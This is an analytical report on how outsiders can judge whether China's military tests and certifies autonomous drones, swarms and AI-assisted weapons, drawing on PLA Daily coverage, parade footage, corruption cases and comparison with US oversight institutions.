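China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, answers to the Party's propaganda department. It has a mass audience at home and reaches foreigners through CGTN, its international channel, and CCTV+, which supplies footage to broadcasters abroad. The PLA also has its own outlets, including China Military Bugle, a social media account run by the PLA News Media Center. Seawaves, a naval news site, cites the account on China's new frigates.

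The Ministry of National Defense makes announcements to journalists and foreign governments, such as its disclosure in January 2026 that Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the CMC, was under investigation. The ministry doesn't run weapons testing, which is the job of the CMC's Equipment Development Department. If a ministry spokesman said that a drone had entered service, he would be giving the official position but relying on other people's judgment of the drone.

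### PLA Daily on the commander's authority

Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, has made the largest public study of PLA Daily's coverage of AI and command. He collected more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 and selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control.

Lim searched the full text of the articles for Chinese keywords and identified themes from combinations of words and nearby phrases. An article counted as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a human commander the final decision, or responsibility for it. Typical phrases were "the commander decides" and "human-in-the-loop." Because no person or automated classifier sorted the articles, Lim presents his figures as a measure of how often the paper frames an issue in a certain way, not as the result of a close reading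 of each article.

The number of PLA Daily articles affirming the commander's authority rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while the number mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513. As a share of AI coverage, the affirming articles rose much less, from 4.7 percent to 6.1 percent. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, which accounts for most of the increase in affirming articles. The figures are good evidence that PLA Daily kept repeating the principle as its AI coverage grew, but weaker evidence that concern in the paper about machines taking over had increased.

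The keyword method could also pick up PLA Daily articles that use "human-in-the-loop" to describe the US military rather than China's, since the phrase is common in American policy. Lim doesn't report reading a sample to see how often this happened, though he offers the counts to anyone who asks.

Lim mainly examines whether Chinese leaders hope to use AI to make up for officers they don't trust, as Bresnick and colleagues suggested in their essay on procurement requests. He found almost no support for the idea in PLA Daily, whose writers allow AI to process information and suggest options but reserve the decision for the commander. They usually justify this on professional grounds, arguing that only a human can bear responsibility for war. Meanwhile, Xi has removed most of the senior commanders. By August 2026 the CMC had two members left, Xi and a career discipline inspector.

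Lim describes the articles as evidence of "institutional commitment" but not of sincerity. Commitment here means that the PLA has repeatedly authorized a position and has not revised it. An official newspaper can't show whether officers believe that position. A general could approve an article about human control and still ask engineers for a drone that doesn't need it.

Even a sincere commitment would be too general to serve as a testing rule. To apply "the commander decides" to an attack drone, PLA testers would have to settle whether an operator must approve each target, or only approve the mission and be able to cancel it. They would also need to decide how many seconds the operator gets, and what the drone should do if jamming cuts its radio link. They could then jam the link on 50 flights and fail any drone that attacked without permission. PLA Daily's general position would fit several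 answers, since its writers accept that commanders may delegate limited autonomy as long as they can intervene. A GJB clause that settled these points would be better evidence of a rule than all 153 articles.

Lim is also careful to treat PLA Daily's omissions as evidence of what the PLA allows itself to print, which may be much less than its officers know. The newspaper does publish some bad news, though, including complaints about fabricated data.

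### The September 2025 parade

On September 3, 2025, the PLA paraded through Beijing to mark 80 years since the end of the Second World War. Three formations consisted of unmanned systems. The table combines three sources: the official descriptions that gywb.cn (2025), a newspaper site in Guiyang, published on September 4; the site's September 3 edition (2025); and an English list in CGTN's *China showcases unmanned aerial combat weapons* (2025).

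| Formation | Systems shown | What they can do, by the official account | Who supplied the formation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Vehicles for reconnaissance and strike, for clearing mines and explosives, and for supporting infantry squads | Attack, open routes, carry supplies and evacuate the wounded | Mainly the army's 71st Group Army |
| Sea | Underwater vehicles, boats and a minelaying system | Lay mines covertly, detect and identify targets autonomously, attack as a networked swarm | Led by an unnamed navy unit |
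| Air | Reconnaissance-and-strike drones, wingmen for crewed aircraft, "air-dominance" drones and shipborne helicopters | Attack by surprise, cover a wide area, coordinate autonomously | Mainly an unnamed navy regiment and an unnamed air force regiment |

One of the most autonomous weapons on show was a new mine, displayed outside these formations with the underwater weapons. According to the description on gywb.cn, it can identify and attack targets by itself.

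CGTN's *China unveils parade highlights with many new weapons* (2025) reported that Wu Zeke of the CMC's Joint Staff Department told a press conference two weeks before the parade that it would feature only Chinese-made, active-duty main battle equipment. xdplus.cn (2025) gave the Chinese phrase as 国产现役主战装备. The word 现役 means "in active service" and isn't the name of any step in the approval process. Wu was also describing the whole parade, from tanks to nuclear missiles, and didn't address each drone individually.

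The descriptions on gywb.cn are more specific about some crewed aircraft. According to the site, the unit that flew the YY-20A tanker was among the first to be issued the plane (首批列装), which means it had been fielded. The entries for the three unmanned formations contain no such phrase. The closest is a remark that the mine-clearing vehicle can fit into the existing combat system. The omission proves little because each entry is only a few sentences long, though the YY-20A description shows that the site sometimes included this detail.

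Outside analysts doubted that everything on parade was in regular service. Exner, in *Parsing China's Military Parade*, writes that some of the weapons seemed to be under development or available only in small numbers. Satellites had photographed new drones at a rehearsal base near Beijing that June, but TWZ's *China's New Drone Wingmen Look Set For Military Parade Unveiling* (2025) made clear that these might be mock-ups. The PLA also had reasons to include unfinished weapons. Exner lists intimidating adversaries, impressing foreign friends and justifying policy at home among the parade's goals, and analysts and diplomats cited in The Citizen's *China's parade of new weaponry sends message of deterrence* (2025) said it was also aimed at potential arms buyers.

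Years can pass between a drone's first parade and its entry into service. The PLA first paraded the GJ-11, a stealthy attack drone, in 2019. Six years later, an analyst in Domino Theory's *China Showcases Its Military Might With New Vehicles and Drones on Display* said the air force still had no significant numbers in active service and none with frontline units. He described the drone as being in continuous "operational evaluation."

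Better evidence came within weeks. TWZ's *China’s Stealthy GJ-11 ‘Mysterious Dragon’ Soars Out Of The Shadows* (2025) reported that satellite images showed GJ-11s in at least a semi-operational state. CGTN's *PLA Air Force unveils GJ-11 stealth drone in 76th anniversary film* (2025) described a film the air force released on November 11, 2025, in which a GJ-11 leaves its hangar and takes off in formation with two J-20 fighters. TWZ believed this was the first official imagery of the real aircraft. If so, the GJ-11 shown publicly in 2019 was probably a model.

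The satellite images are more useful than the film because the air force didn't choose when or from what angle they were taken. The film shows that the drone can fly near crewed fighters, but not whether software or a person on the ground was flying it, or whether it had passed an operational test. The drones of 2025 may need less than the GJ-11's six years, since China may now develop them faster.

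Much less evidence is available on the other unmanned systems. The 71st Group Army has many brigades, so its name doesn't reveal which soldiers, if any, use the robot vehicles in ordinary training. The unnamed regiments are even harder to track. Later information on the Hurricane 3000, a truck-mounted microwave weapon against drones that was also on parade, came from its maker, Norinco. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch 14*, a newsletter of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, note that Norinco released some of its specifications in January 2026 and gave its range as 3 kilometers. A company would publish such specifications to sell a weapon, and they don't identify a unit that had received one.

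Footage of ordinary training is better evidence than parades. Morris and colleagues also describe CCTV footage from January 4, 2026, in which a navy unit practiced against an opposing force that sent several waves of low-flying attack drones. They conclude that the PLA has made drone warfare part of its annual training requirements. That suggests units have a steady supply of some kind of drone. But cheap target drones would be enough for such an exercise, so the footage can't confirm that any unit had received the models from the parade.

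### The Atlas swarm on television

The swarm demonstration that CCTV broadcast on March 25, 2026, came closer to a test than the parade did, because the drones had a task they could fail. The system, called Atlas, consists of a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. The launch vehicle carried the logo of the China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), a state-owned company, and had first appeared at the Zhuhai airshow in 2024. CCTV+'s *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026) includes a shot list and the script, so readers can compare the footage with the narrator's claims.

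The demonstration took place at a test range with three similar-looking targets. The system scouted the area, picked out the target that represented a command vehicle, and launched drones at it. Zhang Wei, an engineer from an institute of intelligent technology, narrated the attack from a drone's point of view, saying "Let's see if it can hit it" before the drone hit the target.

The hit is evidence that the system could complete the whole sequence at least once, but only weak evidence that it can recognize command vehicles, because choosing at random among the three targets would be right a third of the time. Four correct choices in a row would be more persuasive, since the chance of that at random is 1 in 81. CCTV+ doesn't give the number of attempts, and the clip lasts 79 seconds, so the producers may have picked the best run. CCTV+ also doesn't indicate how the targets differed, whether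 the software had seen them before, or whether anyone tried to jam the drones or hide the vehicle.

The largest numbers come from the script. One launch vehicle can carry 48 drones and release one every three seconds, so a full load would take about two minutes and 20 seconds to launch. One operator can supposedly control up to 96 drones. The shot list includes drones taking off and flying, as well as swarms shown on screens and in an animation, but it doesn't include the number of drones in the air. A viewer could easily conclude that 96 drones had attacked, when the footage may show far fewer.

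No PLA unit appears in the account, and the only person named is an engineer. The demonstration may have been an official test, a sales pitch or an event staged for filming. CCTV+ marked the clip as unavailable in mainland China, so at least this version was meant for foreign audiences.

The NUDT swarm test that CCTV reported in January had a clearer military connection, since the university belongs to the PLA. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) attributed the claim about one soldier and 200 drones to the PLA. According to Morris and colleagues, the software assigns tasks and switches drones between reconnaissance, diversion and attack. But the "single soldier" in a university's test may not come from a unit that has the system.

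The claims for CETC's swarm are also hard to reconcile with PLA Daily's position on human control. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) quotes a 2026 state television video in which engineers say the drones can complete their mission together "even with zero signal" and without human control. An operator who has no signal can't call off an attack. The PLA could reconcile the two positions by counting the order to launch as the commander's final decision, or by requiring the drones to hold fire when they lose contact. The engineers may also have been exaggerating. Only the requirements for the weapon, or a test with the signal cut, would show how much control a commander would keep.

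### The frigate Qinzhou and its algorithm

In spring 2026 several news outlets reported that the Chinese navy had used AI to improve the air defenses of the Qinzhou, a new Type 054B frigate. The claim became stronger as it was repeated. The Chinese text, credited to CCTV's military channel and carried by the news site Huanqiu in late March, says that the ship's new architecture gives it more computing power and that, with "more powerful algorithms," its blind spots against air attack would shrink or even disappear. The text doesn't mention AI or an upgrade, and its only named source is Zhang Yunpeng, who serves on the ship.

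In English, Global Times' *Chinese official media reveals new details on Type 054B frigate* (2026) described the algorithms as "advanced AI algorithms" that allow "near-zero blind spots," although the Chinese text did not mention AI. The broadcast may have mentioned it, but the word "algorithm" alone does not imply AI, since warships used algorithms to track aircraft long before modern AI. In Janes, Majumdar's *China reveals enhanced sensors, ASW role for Type 054B frigate* was more cautious, attributing the claims to Global Times and saying the tools were "intended to" reduce blind spots.

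Other outlets were less careful. A week later, Military Times' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) opened by saying that the navy "is enhancing" the frigate with an AI algorithm, as if work on the ship were under way. When the story reached Argentina, El Cronista's *China confirmó la instalación de nuevo armamento inédito* said China had confirmed the installation of unprecedented new weaponry, and described the blind spots as eliminated. A researcher who counted these articles would find four or five sources for an AI upgrade, but they all go back to one Chinese broadcast.

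The evidence for the ship itself is much stronger. According to Majumdar, the navy commissioned the Qinzhou in May 2025. CCTV reported that month that the ship sank a towed target in its first live-fire session, and Seawaves' *PLA Navy’s second Type 054B frigate commissioned* (2025) relayed the report. The ship has also practiced protecting larger ships from submarines. Neither exercise tested whether it could shoot down an aircraft approaching through a blind spot.

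In May 2026, Japanese patrol planes followed the ship's sister, the Luohe, through the Miyako Strait, between Okinawa and Miyako Island, Janes reported, citing Japan's defense ministry. The ship was far from its base, which confirms that the navy uses the class on long voyages, but the sighting provides no information about the software.

To judge the algorithm, an outsider would want to know how many incoming targets the ship faced with the old software and with the new, how many it missed each time, and who counted. Even the original Chinese report attributes the benefit only to "a certain type of weapon."

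### From display to certification

Some kinds of state media report would be much better evidence than a parade or a single demonstration. The simplest is a report that names a unit. If CCTV reported that a particular brigade of the 71st Group Army had received the reconnaissance-and-strike vehicle, researchers could watch for that brigade in later coverage and check its base in satellite images. Reports of repeated training would add more evidence, especially if they showed the same vehicle in different seasons and with different crews. A unit can borrow a prototype for a week of filming, but it is unlikely to keep one running for a year without spare parts, trained mechanics and a place in the training schedule.

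Reports of faults are also revealing. A soldier who complains that his drone loses its link in the rain, or a mechanic praised for fixing a recurring problem, has probably worked with the machine for some time. PLA reporters have an incentive to omit such details, or to include them only after the problem is solved, so a report that mentions a fault deserves more weight than another report of a successful strike.

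State media coverage or a parade appearance would not prove that a drone was certified, because the PLA can put small batches into service early. The best clue would be an official report that a named drone was undergoing in-service assessment (在役考核), because that step comes after approval for fielding (列装定型) in the EDD's sequence. A report of the approval itself would be more direct evidence, but it would need to include the date and software version to show whether the approval covered the drone now flying.

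Lim's collection could help find such reports. He searched it for statements about command, but a reader could also search the full text for 在役考核 or 列装 near the words for unmanned vehicles, drones and swarms, then check each result for a unit, a date and a type of equipment. The search would miss anything the censors removed, and a small number of results would be hard to interpret. But even one article about a named brigade assessing a named drone would be better evidence of certification than the parade or the swarm footage.

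## Whether formal approval decides what enters service

If Chinese television reported that a brigade was carrying out an in-service assessment of a new drone, readers could infer that the drone had already passed an operational test only if they knew that the PLA keeps to its official sequence. Even if Beijing published the 2022 test and appraisal regulations in full, readers would learn what officers are supposed to do, but not whether a failed test can stop a weapon that a senior commander or a large state company wants in service. There is a reasonable case for either answer, although hardly any of the evidence concerns autonomous systems.

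### Reasons to think that approval binds

The PLA used to be in a weak position to reject what manufacturers offered it. Curriden's (2023) RAND testimony to a US congressional commission, *The Chinese Acquisition Process*, describes the PLA's contracts with the big state-owned arms makers as perfunctory and lacking clear technical obligations. Most traditionally guaranteed the manufacturer a 5 percent profit. The heads of these companies hold a rank equivalent to vice minister, and the Party controls the courts, so Curriden thinks officers who dispute a product probably have little legal recourse.

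The 2022 regulations should have given the military more power. Zhou Chenming, the Beijing researcher who told Chan that the rules would give the PLA the final decision, also said that the PLA would take the initiative in testing and could even help develop new weapons. Officers who join a project early can ask for a realistic test before the manufacturer has settled the design.

The right to reject a product gives a buyer the most leverage when it can buy from someone else. According to Curriden, the PLA has only one company that could lead the work for most major weapons. It has more choice in drones, which Feihong, Tengden and CETC all make, so a threat to reject a company's drone would be more believable.

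According to Curriden, each service's own equipment department seems to oversee the tests of that service's weapons, while the EDD designs and regulates the process. If so, the air force oversees the tests of drones it wants. Its testers have a reason to be strict, because its crews will depend on the drones in a war, but also a reason to be lenient if their superiors have promised the drones by a certain date.

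Under a policy of lifelong liability for quality, which Wang Changqin praised in his 2019 interview, an officer who signed off a faulty drone could be punished long after moving to another job. That might make officers reluctant to approve equipment they doubt, but it might also make them reluctant to record a fault. The effect depends on enforcement, and no public case appears to show the PLA punishing anyone under the policy for approving a weapon that had failed its tests. One such case, with the weapon and the defect named, would be much better evidence of strict testing than the policy itself.

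The best argument that the system works is the equipment it has produced. Curriden calls Chinese weapons development a qualified success and points to hypersonic missiles, anti-ship ballistic missiles and aircraft carriers. When programs ran into trouble, manufacturers kept revising their designs until they had something satisfactory. They probably could not have done so without a good deal of honest testing.

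Good weapons in service don't show that the approval process kept bad ones out. Suppose the PLA tested 100 designs and 70 passed. If approval is binding, units receive only those 70. If commanders overrule half of the failures, units receive 85 designs, of which 15, or about 18 percent, failed. An outsider who looked only at the most impressive weapons would see the same ones in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the outsider would need to know which 30 designs failed and have some evidence of whether units received them.

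Curriden's evidence also comes from aircraft, warships, armored vehicles and ballistic missiles, which generally took 10 to 15 years to develop, and he warns that his conclusions might not apply to software or upgrades. Most of the programs began before Xi's military reforms. A crew will soon notice a leak in a ship, but it could take years to notice a software fault, such as a drone's targeting system confusing trucks with buses when there is snow on the ground.

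### The procurement investigations

On July 26, 2023, the EDD publicly asked people to report misconduct in weapons procurement since 2017. According to AFP's *Chinese military dept launches procurement corruption probe* (2023), the department listed eight types of violation, including leaking secrets, lack of supervision and unfair handling of matters. South China Morning Post's *China’s military disqualifies procurement company for ‘serious risks’ of leaked secrets* adds that the department was looking for people who had helped certain companies win bids. Chinascope's *CCP Military Probes Procurement Fraud Over 6 Years, Possibly Targeting Dissidents*, a summary of a Taiwanese news agency report, also mentions forming cliques and seeking personal gain. None of these accounts lists falsifying test results among the violations.

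AFP's English coverage quoted the EDD as wanting to improve "equipment procurement, bidding and evaluation". Here "evaluation" more likely refers to bids than to weapons. A news report reposted in *PLA (strategic) news, pics, and videos*, a thread on a forum about China's military, refers to violations in "the bidding and review process". The same post gives the starting date as October 2017, a month after Li Shangfu took charge of the department. If that is right, the EDD was asking about Li's time in office, not that of his predecessor, Zhang Youxia.

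The appeal for information supports both sides of the argument. The EDD would hardly have made it unless its officials thought misconduct was a serious problem. They had already opened a complaints hotline in 2019 and, according to Chinascope, assigned a supervision team to each procurement project and recorded negotiations on audio and video. Those measures evidently weren't enough. But the appeal also shows officials trying to enforce the rules, and the military later disqualified at least one firm, China Far East International Tendering, over the risk of leaks. In 2017 the firm had been among the top ten bidding agencies for classified military projects.

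The military made a similar appeal in August 2026 about purchasing in the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles. Reuters reported that the appeal covered materials, engineering projects, food and medical supplies. It had even less to do with weapons testing than the first appeal.

Curriden describes a structural weakness in how China's military inspects deliveries. The military representatives who do the inspections are stationed at the arms factories, which traditionally paid their salaries and often hired them after they retired. Many were recent graduates with little technical training. Curriden could not tell whether these arrangements had changed since Xi's reforms. The conflict of interest casts more doubt on acceptance than on certification, but the representatives could also let a manufacturer change a design after the official tests without telling anyone.

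### What the courts have proved

Li Shangfu headed the EDD from 2017 to 2022 and became defense minister in March 2023, but lost that post in October. On May 7, 2026, a military court convicted him of accepting and offering bribes and gave him a suspended death sentence, according to Associated Press' *China gives suspended death sentences to 2 former defense ministers* (2026). Gokce (2026), in *China's 2 ex-defense chiefs given suspended death sentence over graft*, reports that the sentence will become life imprisonment without parole after two years. The published charges don't mention tests.

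A less famous case is closer to weapons approval. Reuters' *China sentences former defence industry regulator to 10 years for graft* (2026) reports that a court sentenced Zhang Jianhua in August 2026 to 10 years in prison for taking more than 55 million yuan (about $8 million) in bribes between 2008 and 2025. He had been a deputy director of SASTIND, the civilian agency that regulates the defense industry, and had run its center for reviewing military projects. The court found that he had helped people with "administrative approvals" and equity investments.

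"Administrative approvals" probably doesn't refer to certification. SASTIND and the EDD license companies to work in the defense industry, and a bribe might have bought such a license or support for a project. The verdict is good evidence that people paid for favorable decisions in the defense sector, but it doesn't show that anyone paid for a weapon to pass its tests.

### What officials and unnamed sources allege

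Zhang Youxia was the EDD's first head (Cheung 2019, *Keeping Up with the Jundui*) and became vice chairman of the CMC in 2017. The defense ministry announced on January 24, 2026, that he was under investigation. He lost his seat on the state CMC in late August (Reuters, *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption*). On September 21 the Party's leaders approved his expulsion from the Party, subject to confirmation by the Central Committee, and said that his case would go to military prosecutors. The CMC had already expelled him from the military. No verdict appears to have been made public by early December.

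Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reports allegations that the two generals formed cliques, were disloyal to the Party, and took huge bribes for helping people win promotion. Investigators also accused them of dereliction of duty. In principle that could include neglecting weapons tests, but Xinhua doesn't connect it to testing.

In 2024, officials accused Li of severely polluting the political environment of the military equipment sector, according to LatestLY's *China Sentences Former Defence Ministers Wei Fenghe and Li Shangfu to Death*. This accusation is similarly vague and could refer to rigged bids, paid promotions, dishonest test reviews or all three.

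In January 2024 Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that US intelligence had found serious defects in China's missile force, including missiles filled with water instead of fuel. Arms Control Today's *Chinese Military Purge Said to Show Corruption, Weakness* treats the flaws as possible rather than established. The detail about water may come from a mistranslation, because 注水 literally means adding water but can also mean padding or inflating something. Even if the report was accurate, the missiles' design could have passed every test and the defects could have come from theft or neglect after delivery.

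The US government has been more cautious in public. JURIST's *US Department of Defense says corruption slows military modernization in China* quotes a Defense Department report that the 2023 investigations "may have disrupted" progress toward the PLA's 2027 modernization goals. At least 15 senior officers and defense executives lost their posts in the second half of that year. The concern was about delays across the whole military, which don't show that anyone falsified a test.

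### Complaints about fabricated data

PLA Daily's complaints about fabricated data sound more closely related to testing. Lim searched for them, among other themes, in his study of the newspaper. They are hard to dismiss because the CMC's own newspaper published them.

Lim's keyword matches, however, can't show which kind of data a writer meant, and soldiers produce many kinds, including shooting scores, maintenance logs, exercise results and measurements from weapons tests. If a writer complained that an infantry company had inflated its shooting scores, that would suggest a habit of telling superiors what they want to hear, which might extend to test ranges. A complaint that testers had altered the record of how far a drone missed its target would be direct evidence about certification. A researcher could look for complaints about testing by searching the newspaper for 数据造假 (data fabrication)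 near 试验 (test) and reading every result.

Falsified exercise data could also undermine the testing of an autonomous system, even if the testers were honest. Suppose troops recorded decoys as real vehicles to improve their scores, and engineers used those records both to train a targeting model and to test it. The model would score well for identifying decoys as real vehicles. An operational test with physical decoys might expose the problem, as long as the testers knew which vehicles were real.

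### Routes around full approval

Trial issue is the best-documented way for equipment to reach troops before full approval. Curriden writes that the PLA first makes a small number of some weapons and gives them to operational units for further testing, and that the units' comments can lead to changes in later versions. The first versions of the Type 98 tank and the Type 052 destroyer were so unsatisfactory that the PLA bought relatively few while it waited for improvements.

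This practice doesn't necessarily break the rules, since the configuration standard permits some early production and operational tests require troops to use the equipment. A brigade photographed with a new swarm might therefore still be taking part in the approval process. No public source appears to document a named swarm being issued to troops for trial. The closest case among autonomous systems is the GJ-11 stealth drone, for which an "operational evaluation" has been reported.

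Commercial purchase is harder to document. The CMC Equipment Development Department (EDD) runs a program called 慧眼行动 (roughly "Operation Discerning Eye") to find useful technology outside the defense sector. *2023 年度“慧眼行动”创新成果征集公告* (2023), the program's call for that year's entries, invited private companies, universities and state laboratories to submit innovations for rapid conversion into military equipment. Each innovation had to rest on a workable principle, have an important military use and have received no military equipment funding before. Applicants had to deliver their proposals on disc through classified channels.

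The program gives a small drone company a quick way to reach military buyers, but the call doesn't offer successful applicants an exemption from official tests. The military adopts some civilian products, since its acceptance standard has a provision for inspecting them. However, no public source appears to document a PLA unit using an unapproved commercial autonomous system. Such purchases would be easy to miss if units bought a few cheap drones at a time.

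Unapproved autonomous weapons could also enter service through experimental units, but again no public source appears to show such a unit keeping them in regular use. NUDT sought its self-driving counter-drone vehicle for research and teaching, not to equip a combat unit.

Upgrades may matter more for autonomy than any of these. The page of PLA Daily that carried Wang Changqin's interview also described an exercise by an artillery regiment in Xinjiang, in western China. Most of the regiment's guns had recently been upgraded. One of its leaders said "we" had added software, including a program that updated combat data automatically, and had connected the guns to newly issued laser rangefinders and night-vision devices. The report doesn't mention who tested the software or approved its use. A drone could get a new target-recognition program in much the same way.

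Another report on that page describes troops looking for the limits of equipment after they had received it. A paramilitary police unit flew a drone that had recently entered service into strong wind, where it drifted and its signal faltered. Normal practice was to bring it back, but the operator kept flying and steadied the picture by climbing out of the gust. One of the unit's leaders said they had deliberately tried out the new equipment in storms and desert. Official testers may already have measured how much wind the drone could stand, in which case the unit was training close to that limit or beyond it, but if they hadn't, the operator was doing part of the testers' work.

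### Why a corruption case is not a test result

A conviction for bribery in procurement makes dishonest testing more plausible, but it doesn't show where in the process the dishonesty occurred or which weapons it affected. If a company bribed an official to choose its drone swarm over a competitor's, honest testers could still reject the drones or find that they work well. A company could also win a contract fairly and then pay someone to change the test results.

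The dates weaken the connection with today's autonomous systems. Zhang Youxia left the EDD in 2017 and Li in 2022. Many of the unmanned systems in the September 2025 parade were new to the public, and their later tests, if they had any, probably took place after both men had left. Officials they promoted may have stayed, but no drone or AI system appears in the published charges.

The published charges also do not prove that the tests were honest. Chinese authorities publish short summaries of these cases, and if investigators had discovered that a missile or a drone passed a faked test, the PLA would have a strong reason not to tell foreign militaries. Politics may also affect which offenses the authorities pursue. The Associated Press notes that Xi has used the anti-corruption campaign to strengthen political loyalty and control, so the charges against a general may not include everything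 his accusers hold against him.

The investigations could even make approval more reliable, because an officer who has seen two former heads of the EDD investigated may insist on a complete file before signing anything. But the officer may also avoid signing at all, and a drone that has passed its tests could then stay in storage until someone else is willing to approve it.

Many other things can delay a weapon that works. Curriden notes that supply problems were still limiting mass production of Chinese military jet engines in March 2023, which might delay a drone that needs one. The PLA may prefer to wait for the next version, because Chinese manufacturers often start on an upgrade once a weapon goes into production. A unit may lack trained operators, or its commanders may not have decided how to use a swarm. A failed test is therefore only one of several possible reasons why a drone might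 appear at a parade and then not be seen for three years.

### Evidence that would connect a test to a decision

To show that approval decides what enters service, an outsider would need to know which version of a drone the testers examined, what they found and when, and what the officials in charge then did. A drone that passed its tests and reached a brigade a year later would fit the official sequence, but the air force might have decided to issue it whatever the tests found.

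Failed tests would be more informative, especially if someone powerful wanted the weapon. Suppose a drone that Xi had inspected on parade failed to find its targets in an operational test, and the air force issued it only after the manufacturer had fixed the fault and testers had repeated the test. That would be strong evidence that approval was binding in at least one important case. If a brigade instead received the unchanged drone a month after the failure, approval would not have decided whether it entered service. Outsiders would need many such cases to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

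Some of this evidence could become public even if the PLA never releases its test files. A court might convict an official of falsifying test results for a named weapon, or a military newspaper might praise a tester who refused to pass one because of a fault. Researchers could then look for that weapon in procurement notices, training reports and satellite images, and check whether units received it before or after the manufacturer corrected the problem.

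For an autonomous system, researchers would also need to know which software version was tested and which was delivered. If testers failed version 3.1 of a swarm's control software in May and a brigade received version 3.2 in July, the manufacturer might have fixed the problem, but only a record of a second test would show that anyone had checked.

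## Judging Chinese practice by American practice

The Pentagon publishes its policy on autonomous weapons, and for decades it also published many of its test findings. An analyst who can't find out how the PLA certifies a new drone may start from how the American military would do it. The comparison can suggest what to look for, but it can also lead the analyst to assume China has institutions that it lacks, or to overlook safeguards that take a different form there.

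### Mirror-imaging and the ALFA submarine

Intelligence analysts call this habit mirror-imaging. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a CIA book on errors of reasoning, defines it as filling gaps in knowledge by assuming the other side will act as the United States would in similar circumstances. In his example, American intelligence had evidence in 1977 of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed the evidence because they could think of no enemy on whom South Africa could usefully drop a nuclear bomb. They were judging South Africa's interests as Americans saw them. Heuer accepts that analysts sometimes have nothing better than a mirror image to go on, but he warns them not to put much confidence in it.

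A Cold War dispute over a Soviet submarine shows the same mistake. *The ALFA SSN* (Thamm 1993) describes how people walking by the river in Leningrad in 1969 saw a small, streamlined submarine, later known in the West as the ALFA. Herb Lord, an American naval intelligence analyst, spent years collecting photographs and reports of unusually shiny hull sections. He concluded that the Soviets were building submarines from titanium, with a compact new reactor and perhaps enough automation to run with a small crew. The US Navy did not accept this until about 1979.

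Some of the objections concerned physics. Titanium must be shielded from the air during welding, and metallurgists doubted that a dirty shipyard could weld plates that size. Their doubt was reasonable but wrong. The argument over the crew was closer to mirror-imaging, because it relied partly on an American view of what was responsible, which had no bearing on what the Soviet Navy had built. Sources reported crews of 15, or of between 18 and 45. The team of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the American nuclear submarine program, thought that so few people could not operate such a vessel and that automating so many vital controls was irresponsible. The reports were shelved for a time.

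Other assumptions erred in the opposite direction. Many American analysts thought that the Soviets were too cautious to put several new technologies into one class of submarine, and that they cared little whether their sailors survived. The ALFA class did combine several new technologies, and it had a detachable sphere that could carry the whole crew to the surface.

The American worries about safety had some basis. The first ALFA suffered a catastrophic reactor failure during its sea trials, but the Soviets kept going and had at least six of the submarines in operation by 1985. American standards helped in judging the danger but were little help in predicting how the Soviets would respond to it. The submarines did exist, though Thamm may be unfair to the skeptics, since he took over Lord's project and is defending his own side of the argument.

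### Looking for a Chinese senior review

It is especially tempting to assume that China has its own versions of two American institutions. One is a special review of autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers such weapons from design to use. It requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development starts and again before fielding. Officials use a flow chart to determine which weapons need this approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that the directive requires hardware and software testing, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and operator training on the system's limits.

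The other institution is the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). It oversees operational tests independently of the services that buy the weapons and reports its findings to the secretary of defense and Congress.

Public sources do not show a Chinese equivalent of either. The PLA's test and appraisal sequence covers military equipment in general, and none of its published rules appears to require extra approval for autonomous weapons. In 2022, Metcalf found no public PLA policy on the ethics of military AI. A secret rule could exist, but an analyst would need more evidence for it than the existence of an American one.

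The case that China has an equivalent of DOT&E is also weak. The officials who manage tests belong to the EDD, which also manages purchases. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that China had set up a special department to manage testing, but they still urged more independence for operational tests and cited DOT&E as the model. An analyst who reads "official test institution" in a Chinese standard and pictures DOT&E is assuming that the institution is independent.

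These assumptions can lead analysts to misread the evidence. They might mistake a photograph of generals inspecting a drone for evidence of a senior review. An analyst used to DOT&E's annual reports might take the lack of a Chinese equivalent as a sign that the PLA is hiding bad results, although no Chinese body is known to be required to publish one.

### The American institutions in 2026

The American side of the comparison has also changed. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, NSPM-11, required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced human judgment over the use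 of force. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised directive appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest available for comparison.

It is also unclear how often the senior review takes place. After the 2023 revision, the defense news site Breaking Defense reported on an official statement implying that no weapon had ever been required to go through it. Either no program had met the conditions for review, or the Pentagon had granted waivers. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need. Later official statements were more ambiguous. An outsider at that time would have struggled to name one American drone that had passed the review, and would have found it even harder to name one that had passed a similar Chinese review.

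In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth ordered cuts to DOT&E functions that he considered redundant or that the law did not require. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that he cut the office's authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30, though staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. The number of programs it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or been canceled. GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. GAO described this as a risk and did not confirm any case of a faulty weapon reaching troops.

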